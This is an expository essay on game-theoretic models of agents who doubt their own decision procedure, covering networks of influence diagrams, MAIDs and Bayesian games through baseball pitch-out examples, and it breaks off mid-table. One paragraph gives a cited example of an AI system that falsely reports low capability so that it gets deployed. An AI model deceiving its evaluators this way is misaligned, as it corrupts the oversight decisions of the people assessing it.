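# Agents unsure of their own decision procedure, and why their self-models may not form a loop

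## Games drawn as diagrams

An agent is unsure of its own decision procedure when it doubts that its current reasoning will determine what it does later. For example, Bob manages a baseball team that is pitching, and Alice's team has a runner on base. Alice can tell the runner to steal, which means to sprint for the next base during the pitch. Bob can call a pitch-out, a pitch thrown wide of the batter so that the catcher can get the ball to the base in time. A pitch-out raises the chance of catching the runner but wastes a pitch if nobody runs. Bob is planning for two pitches and can work out a sensible call for each. But experts have recommended the pitch-out, and a manager who follows them can blame them afterwards. Bob thinks there is a 0.3 chance that he will give in to that pressure on the second pitch and call a pitch-out whatever he had planned.

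Bob's case comes from the computer scientists Ya'akov Gal and Avi Pfeffer, whose paper also provides the main formal treatment of agents like him. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2008) gives a notation for games in which people may not do what they ought to. Bob's situation raises two questions. How can he treat his own possible lapse as a fact to plan around when he is also the one choosing? And when does such reasoning have no answer, because what Bob expects himself to do depends, through his other expectations about himself, on what he expects himself to do? Both answers rest on fairly standard tools from probability and game theory.

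### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a way of writing down the joint probabilities of many variables piece by piece. It is a graph whose nodes are random variables and whose arrows stand for direct influence. The nodes with an arrow into a variable are its parents. Each node carries a conditional probability distribution, or CPD: a table with a probability for each value of the variable, given each combination of values of its parents. The probability of a complete state of affairs is then a product with one factor per node:

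P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × P(x₂ | pa₂) × … × P(xₙ | paₙ)

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of the i-th variable. Gal and Pfeffer illustrate this with two managers who follow fixed habits. Alice's team leads with probability 0.4. When it leads, she orders a steal with probability 0.75 and Bob calls a pitch-out with probability 0.9. A runner who steals into a pitch-out is out with probability 0.8. The chance that all four things happen is 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.216.

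The network is appealing because it is compact. A full table for n yes-or-no variables needs 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, while the network needs only a small table at each node.

The graph must have no directed cycle, meaning no path that follows the arrows back to where it started. This condition ensures that the product is a probability distribution. Without a cycle, one can list the variables so that parents always come before their children. The last variable on the list has no children, so it appears only in its own factor. With the other variables held fixed, that factor sums to 1 over the last variable's values, so summing the product over those values removes the factor. Repeating this step for each remaining variable, from the end of the list to the start, shows that the whole product sums to 1. Since no factor is negative, the product is a distribution.

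If the diagram has a cycle, the argument has no starting point, and its conclusion can fail. Let X and Y be yes-or-no variables, each the parent of the other. If X always equals Y and Y always equals X, the product of their conditional probabilities is 1 for yes-yes and 1 for no-no, so the total is 2. If X always equals Y but Y is always the opposite of X, the product is 0 for every combination, so the total is 0. In general, let a and b be the probability that X is yes when Y is yes and when Y is no, and let c and d be the probability that Y is yes when X is yes and when X is no. The four products then add up to 1 + (a − b)(c − d). This equals 1 only if a = b or c = d, which means that one variable does not depend on the other and there is no real cycle. This arithmetic underlies Bob's worry about expectations that depend on themselves, and it is why Gal and Pfeffer forbid an agent's models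 of itself to form a loop.

### Adding decisions and payoffs

A Bayesian network can describe managers with fixed habits, but not a manager who is free to choose and wants to choose well. In the 1970s, decision analysts developed influence diagrams, which can represent a single decision-maker of this kind. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, extended these diagrams to several agents and called them MAIDs.

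Like a Bayesian network, a MAID is a directed graph without cycles, but it has three kinds of nodes. Chance nodes are variables with CPDs, as in a Bayesian network. A decision node belongs to one agent and lists the actions open to that agent. It has no CPD because the agent has yet to choose. A utility node also belongs to one agent and holds a number determined by the values of its parents. An agent's payoff is the sum of its utility nodes. Arrows into chance and utility nodes represent dependence. Arrows into a decision node come from its informational parents, the variables whose values the agent observes before deciding. In the baseball game, the leader of the match is an informational parent of both managers' calls. No arrow connects the two calls because Alice and Bob make them at the same time.

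A pure strategy for a decision names one action for each combination of values of the informational parents. A mixed strategy names a probability distribution over the actions for each combination. That makes a mixed strategy exactly the same kind of object as a CPD, and the method of Koller and Milch turns on this. Write a strategy into every decision node, and the MAID becomes an ordinary Bayesian network with no free choices left in it. If σ stands for the whole set of strategies and P^σ for the distribution of that network, the expected utility of agent α is

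EU_α(σ) = Σ_U Σ_u P^σ(U = u) × u

where U runs over the utility nodes of α and u over the values of each.

A best response is a strategy that gives an agent the highest expected utility it can get while everyone else's strategies stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for every decision in the diagram, in which each agent's strategies are together a best response to everyone else's.

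### The pitch-out game

Gal and Pfeffer report an equilibrium for their baseball game in which, when Alice leads, she steals with probability 0.2 and Bob pitches out with probability 0.3. That equilibrium does not follow from the payoffs they print. If Bob pitches out, a steal is worth 0.8 × (−60) + 0.2 × 110 = −26 to a leading Alice, and staying put is worth 10. If he does not, a steal is worth 0.6 × (−80) + 0.4 × 110 = −4, and staying put is worth 0. Staying is better for her whatever Bob does, so she should never steal. The same holds when Bob leads, where a steal is worth −50 or −16 and staying is worth 20 or 0, although the reported equilibrium has her stealing with probability 0.8. Perhaps the tables contain a misprint. The definitions do not depend on the tables, but anyone who wants to follow the reasoning by hand needs a different game.

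A smaller one will do. There is one pitch, neither manager observes anything beforehand, and the game is zero-sum, so that Bob loses whatever Alice gains. These are Alice's payoffs, chosen for easy arithmetic and taken from neither paper:

| | Bob pitches out | Bob does not |
|---|---|---|
| Alice steals | −3 | +1 |
| Alice stays | +1 | 0 |

As a MAID this is two decision nodes without informational parents, and two utility nodes with both decisions as parents.

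No pair of definite actions is stable. If Alice steals, Bob wants to pitch out; if he pitches out, she wants to stay; if she stays, he prefers not to pitch out; and if he does not pitch out, she wants to steal. Suppose Bob pitches out with probability q. Alice's average payoff is −3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 4q if she steals and q if she stays, so she prefers to steal when q is below 0.2, prefers to stay when it is above 0.2, and is indifferent at 0.2. Suppose Alice steals with probability p. Her average payoff is 1 − 4p if Bob pitches out and p if he does not. Bob wants to minimize her payoff, so he pitches out when p is above 0.2, does not when it is below 0.2, and is indifferent at 0.2. The only equilibrium has both probabilities at 0.2, with average payoffs of 0.2 for Alice and −0.2 for Bob.

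Alice can't exploit Bob if he pitches out with probability 0.2. If she knows that he pitches out with some other probability q, she can get the larger of 1 − 4q and q, which is 0.3 at q = 0.3 and 0.6 at q = 0.1. Bob therefore loses four times as much for each percentage point below 0.2 as for each point above it.

### When an equilibrium must exist

Gal and Pfeffer state that any MAID has at least one Nash equilibrium. This holds because their definition of a MAID requires perfect recall, also called no forgetting. Under this condition, each agent's decisions are ordered, and the informational parents of each decision include the agent's earlier decisions and everything the agent observed when making them.

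Why memory should matter is clearest from the two-step argument that Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, give for the result. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game, provided that agents may randomise over whole plans: an agent draws one complete plan at the start, with an action for every situation it could meet, and sticks to it. Agents in a MAID randomise afresh at each decision instead. The second step closes the gap. If an agent has perfect recall, then for every way of randomising over whole plans there is a way of randomising decision by decision that gives every outcome the same probability. Roughly, the agent can see what it did before and make its next draw depend on that. (The vocabulary is a trap here. Hammond and colleagues call the decision-by-decision kind "behavioural" and keep the word "mixed" for whole plans,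 whereas in Gal and Pfeffer's usage, the one adopted above, a mixed strategy is the decision-by-decision kind.)

A game can lose its equilibrium when a player forgets his earlier move. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a variation on matching pennies, the game in which two players each show heads or tails and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. In the variation, one player has to submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day, when he no longer remembers what he submitted. He loses automatically if he confirms a different move from the one he submitted.

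If his opponent shows heads half the time, the forgetful player does best never to contradict himself. Without memory, he can guarantee that only by always choosing the same side, since any randomising risks a forfeit. But then his opponent no longer wants to play half and half. If the opponent instead favours one side even slightly, the forgetful player's best reply is again a single fixed side. The opponent's best reply to that is also a fixed side, which makes the forgetful player want to switch, so no pair of strategies is stable. A stable pair would exist if the forgetful player could toss one coin beforehand and use it for both of his moves. Fox and colleagues construct a second example with the same result for a player who cannot remember whether he has already moved.

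The theorem also holds under a weaker condition than perfect recall. Hammond and colleagues explain that an equilibrium is still guaranteed to exist if an agent's own decisions do not depend on one another in a circle. One decision depends on another if the best rule for the first can change with the rule for the second. The forgetful player fails this weaker condition too, because the best choice for each of his two moves depends on how he makes the other.

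Bob, by contrast, remembers his first call when he makes his second. But he is unsure whether he will make the call he works out to be best. A plain MAID can't represent that uncertainty, because the strategy at a decision node is both the recommendation for what he should do and the prediction of what he will do.

### Bayesian games

Economists' standard model of players who are unsure about one another is the Bayesian game, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1967. Each agent has a set of possible types, and a type represents all the private information the agent has when play begins. An agent i of type tᵢ has beliefs pᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) about the others' types, and its utility uᵢ(t, c) may depend on everybody's types t and actions c. A strategy assigns a distribution over actions to each type. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each type's distribution is a best response, given its beliefs and the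 other agents' strategies.

Suppose that in the pitch-out game, Alice's runner has a hidden injury half the time, and a steal with an injured runner brings her −3 whatever Bob does. Alice knows whether the runner is hurt, but Bob knows only the odds. Alice therefore has two types, and the type with the hurt runner always stays. For Bob to be indifferent, the overall probability of a steal must still be 0.2, so the type with the healthy runner steals with probability 0.4. Bob pitches out with probability 0.2, as before.

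In a game of this kind, every agent knows its own type and every type plays a best response. Neither assumption fits Bob, who expects to pitch out against his own better judgement. Adding a "pressured" type of Bob, with different payoffs that make the pitch-out the best call, would not capture this, because that type would want to pitch out.

Gal and Pfeffer object more generally that a type combines facts about the game with a player's beliefs. In poker, a player's type has to include both the cards in her hand and her opinion of how often her opponent bluffs. They prove that any Bayesian game can be translated into their notation with only linear growth in size, and they sketch a translation the other way, which may produce something exponentially larger. They do not claim that their notation can describe games that Bayesian games cannot. The case for the notation is that it is smaller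 and easier to read, and that it separates what an agent should do from what the agent will do.

### Where networks of influence diagrams come from

In the first paper in this line of work, *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions*, Milch and Koller (2000) used Bayesian networks to compute what agents believe about each other's beliefs, and an influence diagram to predict what one of them would do. They left aside cases where several agents act. MAIDs removed that limit a year later, and Koller and Milch (2003) published a journal version under the same title. Their interest was largely computational. They worked out which decisions bear on which others, then used this to split a large game into small ones and solve those in turn. In one test, 34 landowners along a road each chose what to build. The tree for this game would have 3⁶⁸ end points, and their program solved the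 game in about an hour and 21 minutes.

All of this assumes the classical picture, in which everyone knows the game and plays it as well as possible. Gal and Pfeffer thought this picture poorly described real agents, who may be partly irrational, rely on a wrong model of the world, or not know how their opponents decide. So they introduced networks of influence diagrams, or NIDs, in *A Language for Modeling Agents' Decision Making Processes in Games* (2003). They also published a workshop paper that year on modelling opponents in repeated games and a conference paper in 2004 on rationality and belief. Their 2008 journal paper revises and expands all three. A NID is a graph whose nodes are MAIDs, each representing one way of seeing the game and deciding in it. Special chance nodes represent which MAID an agent believes that another agent, or the agent itself, is using.

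The 2008 paper also reports a practical trial on rock-paper-scissors. Gal and Pfeffer built a player that tried to work out whether its opponent was following a simple prediction of the next move, second-guessing that prediction, or going a step further. They ran it against the ten top programs from the first international competition, in ten matches of 3,000 rounds each, and it beat all of them. The conditions somewhat favoured their player, because they had switched off one strong opponent's habit of retreating to equilibrium play when it was losing and had limited every opponent to the last 100 rounds of history, though their own player used only four. The player modelled uncertainty about its opponent's reasoning but not about how it would choose its own next move, so the trial is evidence for NIDs as models of other people's reasoning but doesn't test Bob's kind of doubt.

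## How a model states an agent's doubt about its own procedure

To represent Bob's doubt, a modeller needs two descriptions of the same pitch. In one, Bob weighs up the situation and decides. In the other, the pitch-out happens regardless of what he thinks. A NID gives each description its own diagram and adds a variable that specifies which diagram produces the call.

### Blocks and Mod nodes

Gal and Pfeffer call each MAID in a NID a block, to avoid confusion with the nodes inside it. The small one-pitch game, with payoffs of −3, 1 and 0, can serve as Bob's main block, K. It contains Alice's decision Steal, Bob's decision PitchOut and a utility node for each manager. The other block, L, contains a single chance node, also named PitchOut, which equals "yes" with probability 1. L is an automaton, meaning a block that replaces a decision with a fixed rule. The rule may be random, so another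 automaton could pitch out half the time.

The link between blocks is a special chance node. For an agent β and a decision D, the node Mod[β, D] in block K has blocks as its possible values. If its value is L, then β, in K, takes the owner of D to be using L to make that decision. Its distribution gives the probability of each procedure according to β. Every decision in K has one such node for each agent who decides anything in K, including the decision's own owner. In Bob's case that makes four:

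| Node in K | Whose belief, and about what | Probability of K | Probability of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mod[Alice, Steal] | Alice, about her own call | 1 | 0 |
| Mod[Bob, Steal] | Bob, about Alice's call | 1 | 0 |
| Mod[Alice, PitchOut] | Alice, about Bob's call | 1 | 0 |
| Mod[Bob, PitchOut] | Bob, about his own call | 1 − e | e |

A Mod node can give positive probability only to blocks that contain the decision, as a decision node or a chance node. L has no node for Steal, so the zeros in the top two rows are required. Gal and Pfeffer omit a Mod node from the drawing when it puts probability 1 on its own block, so the only one drawn here is Mod[Bob, PitchOut].

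An arrow also runs from K to L with the label {Bob, PitchOut}, which names the agent who holds the belief and the decision it concerns. If Alice's Mod node also gave L some probability, the same arrow would carry a second label, {Alice, PitchOut}.

An agent self-models in a block when its Mod node for one of its own decisions assigns positive probability to a different block. Bob self-models in K whenever e is above zero. No agent self-models in the first NID that Gal and Pfeffer present, where each manager assigns probability 0.7 to the other following the experts' advice but is certain of using his or her own judgement.

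Mod[Bob, PitchOut] is a parent of the decision PitchOut because the procedure affects the call. But it is not an informational parent, which means Bob doesn't observe it before deciding. Gal and Pfeffer's reason is that a strategy does not specify an action for each value of the Mod node. If it did, Bob's strategy would have one entry for K and one for L, and the entry for L would have no effect, because under L the call is a pitch-out regardless. And if Bob could see which block was in use, he would have no doubt left to model. So his strategy has a single entry, which he has to choose without knowing whether it will determine the call.

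Bob can still have evidence about his procedure, because a Mod node may depend on other nodes in its block. Suppose he hears the crowd before he makes the call, and lapses with probability 0.1 if it is quiet and 0.5 if it is loud. The noise is an informational parent of PitchOut and an ordinary parent of Mod[Bob, PitchOut]. Bob can make his planned call depend on the noise, but not on whether he lapses.

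### From a network to a single diagram

Gal and Pfeffer solve a NID by converting it into one ordinary MAID and looking for an equilibrium there. The conversion has six steps, which apply to Bob's case as follows.

1. Copy each block. A node that does not come after any decision, such as a Mod node here, gets one copy. A chance or utility node that comes after a decision gets one copy per agent, because agents may disagree about what the decision will be and so about what follows from it. Each manager's payoff therefore gets two copies, one as Alice expects it and one as Bob expects it. Block L contributes its only node, PitchOut^L.
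2. Reconnect the copies. Each copy keeps its original table, and its parents are the same agent's versions of the original parents. Bob's versions of the payoffs depend on Bob's versions of the two calls.
3. Add a decision node BR[D]^K for each decision, where BR stands for "best response". This is the point at which the owner chooses. Its informational parents are the owner's versions of whatever the owner observes, which in the one-pitch game is nothing. With two pitches, the node for the second would have Bob's first call among its informational parents. He would remember the call he actually made, which need not be the call he had judged best.
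4. Add a chance node for what each agent believes about each action. There are four of these: Steal_Alice^K, Steal_Bob^K, PitchOut_Alice^K and PitchOut_Bob^K. Each has the matching Mod node as a parent. The owner's node also has the BR node as a parent, and the other agent's node has the owner's node as a parent.
5. Draw arrows between the blocks. If an agent's Mod node in K gives L positive probability, an arrow goes from the owner's node for that action in L to the agent's node for it in K. Bob's case needs one such arrow, from PitchOut^L to PitchOut_Bob^K.
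6. Make each node from step 4 a selector, or "multiplexer" in Gal and Pfeffer's term. PitchOut_Bob^K copies BR[PitchOut]^K if the Mod node equals K, and copies PitchOut^L if it equals L.

The node BR[PitchOut]^K holds what Bob decides, and PitchOut_Bob^K holds what he does. The two nodes have the same value unless the Mod node equals L and Bob decided against a pitch-out.

Selectors of this kind also appear in models with no self-doubt. Zeng and Doshi (2014), in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, use one in a game where two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a pot of gold. One agent solves several candidate models of the other to predict the other's action, and a Mod node determines which prediction the selector copies. The candidate models sit one level below the agent's own, and the nesting stops at models that contain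 no further models. In these diagrams the Mod node ranges only over models of the other agent, so the deciding agent cannot represent doubt about itself.

In the converted diagram, Alice's prediction PitchOut_Alice^K copies PitchOut_Bob^K, which already includes Bob's lapses, so Alice expects lapses at the correct rate even though her own Mod node gives K probability 1. This makes it easy to count a lapse twice. Suppose e is 0.3, and a modeller who wants Alice to know about the lapses also gives L probability 0.3 in Mod[Alice, PitchOut]. Alice will then expect a lapse with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51.

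Every NID can be converted into a plain MAID, so the notation adds no expressive power. It does add interpretation, because it marks Mod[Bob, PitchOut] as a fact about how Bob decides, whereas the converted diagram shows it as just one more chance event. Gal and Pfeffer (2004), in *Reasoning about rationality and beliefs*, had claimed that an earlier version of the language was strictly more expressive than Bayesian games. The 2008 paper drops that claim.

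### What Bob should do and what he will do

An equilibrium σ of the converted MAID gives two strategies for every decision in every block. Let D be a decision that agent α owns in block K, let d be an action, and let pa be the values of what α observes beforehand. The best response strategy θ_K is the strategy that σ assigns to BR[D]^K. It states what α should do, given α's beliefs in K. The actually played strategy φ_K is the distribution of the selector node, given the same observations:

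φ_K(d | pa) = P^σ(D_α^K = d | pa)

It is what α will do in K, after accounting for the chance that α uses other blocks. A NID equilibrium consists of both strategies for every decision in every block.

To see how they are related, split φ_K by the value of α's own Mod node. If the value is K, the selector copies the best response, whose distribution is θ_K. If it is some other block L, the selector copies the owner's action node in L, whose distribution is φ_L. By the law of total probability,

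φ_K(d | pa) = P(Mod = K | pa) × θ_K(d | pa) + Σ_L P(Mod = L | pa) × φ_L(d | pa)

where the sum runs over the blocks other than K. For Bob, who always pitches out in L, this reduces to

φ_K(pitch-out) = (1 − e) × θ_K(pitch-out) + e

If e = 0.3, Bob will pitch out at least 30 percent of the time, and Alice prefers to stay put whenever the rate is above 20 percent. When she stays put, a pitch-out lowers Bob's payoff by 1 and an ordinary pitch leaves it unchanged. He should therefore never pitch out, but he will still do so with probability 0.3.

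The sum contains φ_L rather than θ_L, because the selector copies what the agent does in L, and L may have lapses of its own. If Bob also deliberates in L, and from there slips into a third block M with probability f, then

φ_K = (1 − e) × θ_K + e × [(1 − f) × θ_L + f × φ_M]

This substitution ends because Gal and Pfeffer rule out self-loops, which are cycles of blocks in which the same agent models itself at every step.

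The formula can also be used to check published figures. In their two-pitch version of Bob's story, Gal and Pfeffer report that when Alice leads, Bob should pitch out on the second pitch with probability 0.2 and will do so with probability 0.58. With a lapse probability of 0.3, the second figure should be 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.44. When Bob leads, they report 0.52 and 0.71, but the formula gives 0.7 × 0.52 + 0.3 = 0.664 for the second figure. The reported figures conflict with the paper's own definitions, whatever the payoffs are.

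The conversion has a gap that matters when an automaton responds to what the agent sees. Suppose Bob observes who is leading, and in L he pitches out exactly when Alice leads. The formula evaluates φ_L at the observation Bob makes in K, so if he sees that Alice leads, a lapse always brings a pitch-out. But step 1 gives each block its own copy of the node for the leader, and no later step links the copies. Taken literally, the converted diagram draws the leader in L independently of the leader in K. Alice leads with probability 0.4 in the original game, so a lapse would then bring a pitch-out only 40 percent of the time. Gal and Pfeffer presumably intended the formula, since it fits their verbal description of actual play as a mixture of strategies. The gap doesn't affect their baseball examples, where the automata ignore the leader.

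### Other kinds of uncertainty

Alice could not distinguish a Bob who chose to pitch out with probability 0.3 from a Bob who lapses at that rate. But randomising is a best response only if the actions it mixes are equally good for Bob, and they are not when Alice stays put. The lapsing Bob strictly prefers an ordinary pitch but still calls a pitch-out three times in ten.

Theorists disagree about what a mixed strategy represents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, the main issue is whether players hand their choice to a randomising device or whether the probabilities express something else, such as the opponents' uncertainty about what a player will do. Bob's e fits neither description, because he didn't choose it the way he would choose a device's odds, and the uncertainty is his own as well as Alice's.

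An agent can be unsure about the game without being unsure of its own decision procedure. If Bob doesn't know whether Alice's runner is hurt, he is unsure what a steal will bring, but he may be quite sure how he will make his call. An agent can even be wrong about the game without doubting its procedure. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) gives the example of an AI system whose capability is either low or high. The human evaluator can see the true level and wants to deploy the system only if it reports that level honestly. The system believes that the human sees only its report and wants to deploy it only if it is weak, so it judges that it should always report low capability, and does so. If its capability is high, the human sees the lie and does not deploy it.

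In their framework each model S consists of a MAID and, for each agent i, a probability distribution P_i^S over such models. Foxabbott and colleagues impose a coherence condition:

P_i^S({S′ : P_i^{S′} = P_i^S}) = 1

Agent i is certain that it is in a model where its beliefs are the ones it actually has, so agents know their own beliefs. Bob can know exactly what he believes, including that he has a 0.3 chance of giving in, and still not know which procedure will determine his decision.

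NIDs also use blocks to represent disagreements about the game, so having several blocks doesn't show that an agent doubts himself. In another of Gal and Pfeffer's examples, Bob believes that Alice's runner is slow but gives probability 0.8 to Alice believing the runner is fast. One block has a slow runner and the other a fast one, and Bob's uncertainty is represented in Mod[Bob, Steal], which concerns Alice's decision. A Mod node represents self-modelling only if it belongs to the agent whose decision it concerns. The example also counts against Foxabbott and colleagues' description of NIDs as assuming a common prior, meaning that all differences in belief come from differences in information. Gal and Pfeffer use the example to show how a NID can drop that assumption.

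Finally, an agent may be unsure which theory of rational choice is correct. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues start from a choice between taking only box B and taking both boxes A and B. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take only B, and is empty otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends the act likely to cause the best outcome, which is taking both boxes, because their contents are already fixed. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that is the best evidence of a good outcome, which is taking only B.

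MacAskill and colleagues argue that an agent torn between the theories should hedge, giving extra weight to the theory on which more is at stake. One rule of this kind multiplies the value each theory assigns to an option by the agent's credence in that theory, and adds up the results. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100 and both theories count value in doses. Evidential theory then favours B alone by 9.9 − 1.1 = 8.8 doses, while causal theory favours both boxes by 1. Under this rule the agent should take B alone if its credence in evidential theory is above 1/9.8, or about 10 percent.

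In this example the probabilities are credences in rival standards, and they help determine what the agent should do. Bob regards the lapse as a mistake, so his e is not a credence that the experts are right, and he has no reason to move his judgement partway towards the lapse. Someone could have both doubts, or could be convinced that evidential theory is correct and still expect to take both boxes out of habit.

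### An agent who is wrong about itself

Gal and Pfeffer explain an agent's own Mod node in two ways. They introduce it as representing the agent's beliefs about which block it is using, but when they discuss irrational behaviour, they use it to describe which block the agent actually uses. The actually played strategy has the same two meanings. They define it as what the agent will do according to the model, then explain it as the agent's belief about its own action.

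Within a single block such as K, Bob's estimate of his chance of lapsing equals the actual chance, because the node Mod[Bob, PitchOut] has one number, e, for both. A Bob with only K and L is therefore right about himself by construction, which makes him an aware agent, one that correctly expects its own lapses. The notation doesn't constrain beliefs about other people in this way. In the first baseball NID, Alice believes with probability 0.7 that Bob follows the experts, while the probability in Bob's own node is 0, and Alice can be mistaken without making the model invalid.

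An unaware agent lapses but expects no lapses. A single number can't be both 0.3 and 0, so this case needs one block for what happens and another for what Bob believes:

```
                 R: what happens
                 /             \
         1 − e  /               \  e
               v                 v
   B: the game as            L: always
      Bob sees it               pitch out
```

Both arrows carry the label {Bob, PitchOut}. R and B each contain the full one-pitch game. In R, Bob's own Mod node gives probability 1 − e to B and e to L. In B it gives probability 1 to B, so no arrow runs from B to L. Bob makes his plans in B, where his best response and his actual play are the same. What happens in R is therefore

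φ_R(pitch-out) = (1 − e) × θ_B(pitch-out) + e

The Alice in B is Bob's idea of Alice. She plays against a Bob who never lapses, so B is the original game, and in its solution he pitches out with probability 0.2. With e = 0.3, the pitchout rate in R is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.44, compared with 0.3 for the aware Bob. The real Alice is in R and expects the rate of 0.44.

R also has a decision node for Bob, but the selector in R never copies it. Nothing depends on that node, so every strategy there is a best response, and we cannot use θ_R to determine what Bob ought to do. θ_B is what he should do given his own beliefs. To find what would be best for him given the facts, we have to separately compare his possible calls against the Alice in R.

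Bob might also be half right, expecting to lapse with probability 0.1 when the true figure is 0.3. B then needs an arrow to L with weight 0.1, and the double counting that affected Alice's prediction returns. R copies what Bob does in B, imagined lapses included. If R still gave L a weight of 0.3, the total would be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. In general, if the true rate is e and Bob expects ê, the weight on L in R has to be

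w = (e − ê) / (1 − ê)

so that w + (1 − w) × ê = e. Here w is 2/9. For a Bob who expects more lapses than he has, w would be negative, and this arrangement cannot represent him. The modeller then needs a further block, from which R can take the call that Bob would make on purpose.

Each added block has its own utility nodes, and the conversion copies them for each agent. Under Gal and Pfeffer's definition, Bob's expected utility adds up all his utility nodes in the converted diagram. All the examples from here on use a narrower convention, in which an agent's best response in a block maximises only the agent's own version of that block's utilities. This way, an unaware Bob's choice in B does not depend on payoffs in R that he doesn't know about.

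## Lapses, biases and self-knowledge: the behaviour that follows

Bob's tendency to give in sets a minimum for his pitch-out rate. If he lapses with probability e, he can reach any rate from e to 1 by planning. In the one-pitch game he wants a rate of 0.2, because Alice can't exploit him at that rate. This rate follows from the game's payoffs of −3, 1 and 0. So the lapse hurts him only if e is greater than 0.2.

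### A lapse that Bob foresees

Suppose e is at most 0.2 and Bob knows what it is. He can bring his actual rate to exactly 0.2 if he plans to pitch out with probability

θ = (0.2 − e) / (1 − e)

because (1 − e) × θ + e then equals 0.2. At e = 0.1 he plans 0.111 and plays 0.2. Alice faces the same rate as she would against a Bob with no lapses, so she steals with probability 0.2 and wins 0.2 on average, as before. The lapse costs him nothing.

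At e = 0.3 he can no longer get down to 0.2, even by planning never to pitch out. Alice stays put, and his average loss rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

This generalises. Let s(a) be the probability of action a in an agent's equilibrium strategy, and let l(a) be the probability that the agent lapses into a, so that the l(a) add up to e. If l(a) is no larger than s(a) for any action, the agent can plan each action with probability (s(a) − l(a)) / (1 − e) and will end up playing s exactly. Foreseen lapses into an action therefore don't reduce the agent's payoff until they are more frequent than the action would have been anyway. The lapse rate an agent can offset depends on which action it lapses into. If the pressure on Bob were to skip pitch-outs, he could offset a lapse rate of up to 0.8, since he throws an ordinary pitch 80 percent of the time in equilibrium. At a rate of 0.9, he could pitch out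 at most one time in ten, and Alice would steal every time and win 0.6.

The rule allows Bob some lapses without loss because his equilibrium strategy is mixed. When a single action is best, the others have an equilibrium frequency of zero, so any lapse into them lowers the agent's payoff.

Bob can also lose more if Alice can tell when he is likely to lapse. Suppose the crowd is loud a fifth of the time, and consider the Bob who lapses with probability 0.1 when it is quiet and 0.5 when it is loud. His overall lapse rate is 0.18. If Alice can't hear the crowd, she can respond only to that overall rate, and Bob can raise it to 0.2 with an occasional planned pitch-out. If she can hear it, she stays put whenever it is loud and wins 0.5. Bob's average loss is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.26, although his overall lapse rate is still 0.18.

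### A lapse that Bob does not foresee

An unaware Bob plans to pitch out with probability 0.2, as he would if he never lapsed, so his actual rate is 0.2 + 0.8e. If Alice knows about the lapse, she stays put and wins 1 each time he pitches out, so his average loss equals his pitch-out rate. This also holds for the aware Bob, whose rate never falls below 0.2, so the table gives both quantities in one column.

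| Lapse rate e | Aware Bob plans | Aware Bob's rate and loss | Unaware Bob's rate and loss | Cost of being unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Self-knowledge is worth most at e = 0.2, the highest rate that an aware Bob can fully offset. Above that rate, his plans determine less of what he does, so he gains less from planning well.

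Partial awareness of lapses helps roughly in proportion to its degree. If Bob lapses with probability 0.1 but expects to lapse with probability 0.05, he plans 0.158 and plays 0.242, which is about halfway between the aware and unaware results.

Bob's lapses would do him no harm if Alice were as unaware of them as he is. She would then steal with probability 0.2, and at that rate a pitch-out and an ordinary pitch would both lose him 0.2 on average. The unaware Bob loses because Alice knows about his lapses and he doesn't.

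### Planning around a later lapse

Gal and Pfeffer examine how a foreseen lapse affects earlier decisions. In their two-pitch game, Bob may give in and call a pitch-out on the second pitch, which is worse for him if he also called one on the first. They conclude that he pitches out less on the first pitch because he anticipates the lapse.

Gal and Pfeffer's numbers can't support this conclusion. Under the printed payoffs, stealing is a mistake for Alice whatever Bob does, and the reported second-pitch rates conflict with the mixture formula. The comparison with their benchmark game also fails. They report that Bob never pitches out in that game when his team leads, so he cannot do it less often in the new one.

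The small game gives a cleaner test if the managers play it twice and a second pitch-out lowers Bob's payoff by an extra 1 when he also pitched out the first time. With e = 0.3, he will pitch out on the second pitch three times in ten, so pitching out on the first lowers his later payoff by a further 0.3 on average. He still doesn't hold back on the first pitch, because his equilibrium rate has to leave Alice indifferent between stealing and staying. Nothing has changed for her, so that rate is still 0.2.

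Alice's behaviour changes instead. Bob is now willing to pitch out on the first pitch only if she steals more often, so she steals with probability 0.26. Against a Bob who never lapses, she would steal with probability 0.24, since even he has some reason to avoid the extra loss. Over the two pitches, the Bob who lapses loses 0.56 and the Bob who never lapses loses 0.44.

### A company that may fool itself

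A decision-maker without an opponent does change its own earlier decision. In Gal and Pfeffer's example, a toothpaste company has to decide whether to advertise and then whether to increase production. Sales are high with probability 0.7 if it advertises and 0.5 if it doesn't. The executives worry that advertising will make them overconfident and lead them to put the chance of high sales at 0.9. Psychologists call this kind of wishful thinking motivational bias or positive illusion.

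In the NID, the main block contains the true probabilities, and a block called Bias contains the inflated one. The company's Mod node for the production decision depends on whether it has advertised, and gives Bias probability 1 if it has. Bob's block L is an automaton for the pitch-out, but in Bias the company deliberates about production. It picks the option with the highest expected profit, calculated from the inflated probability.

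Gal and Pfeffer report that an unbiased company would advertise, and that a company aware of its bias would do neither. These are the payoffs they print, with the expected profit worked out from the true probabilities:

| | Profit if sales are high | Profit if sales are low | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
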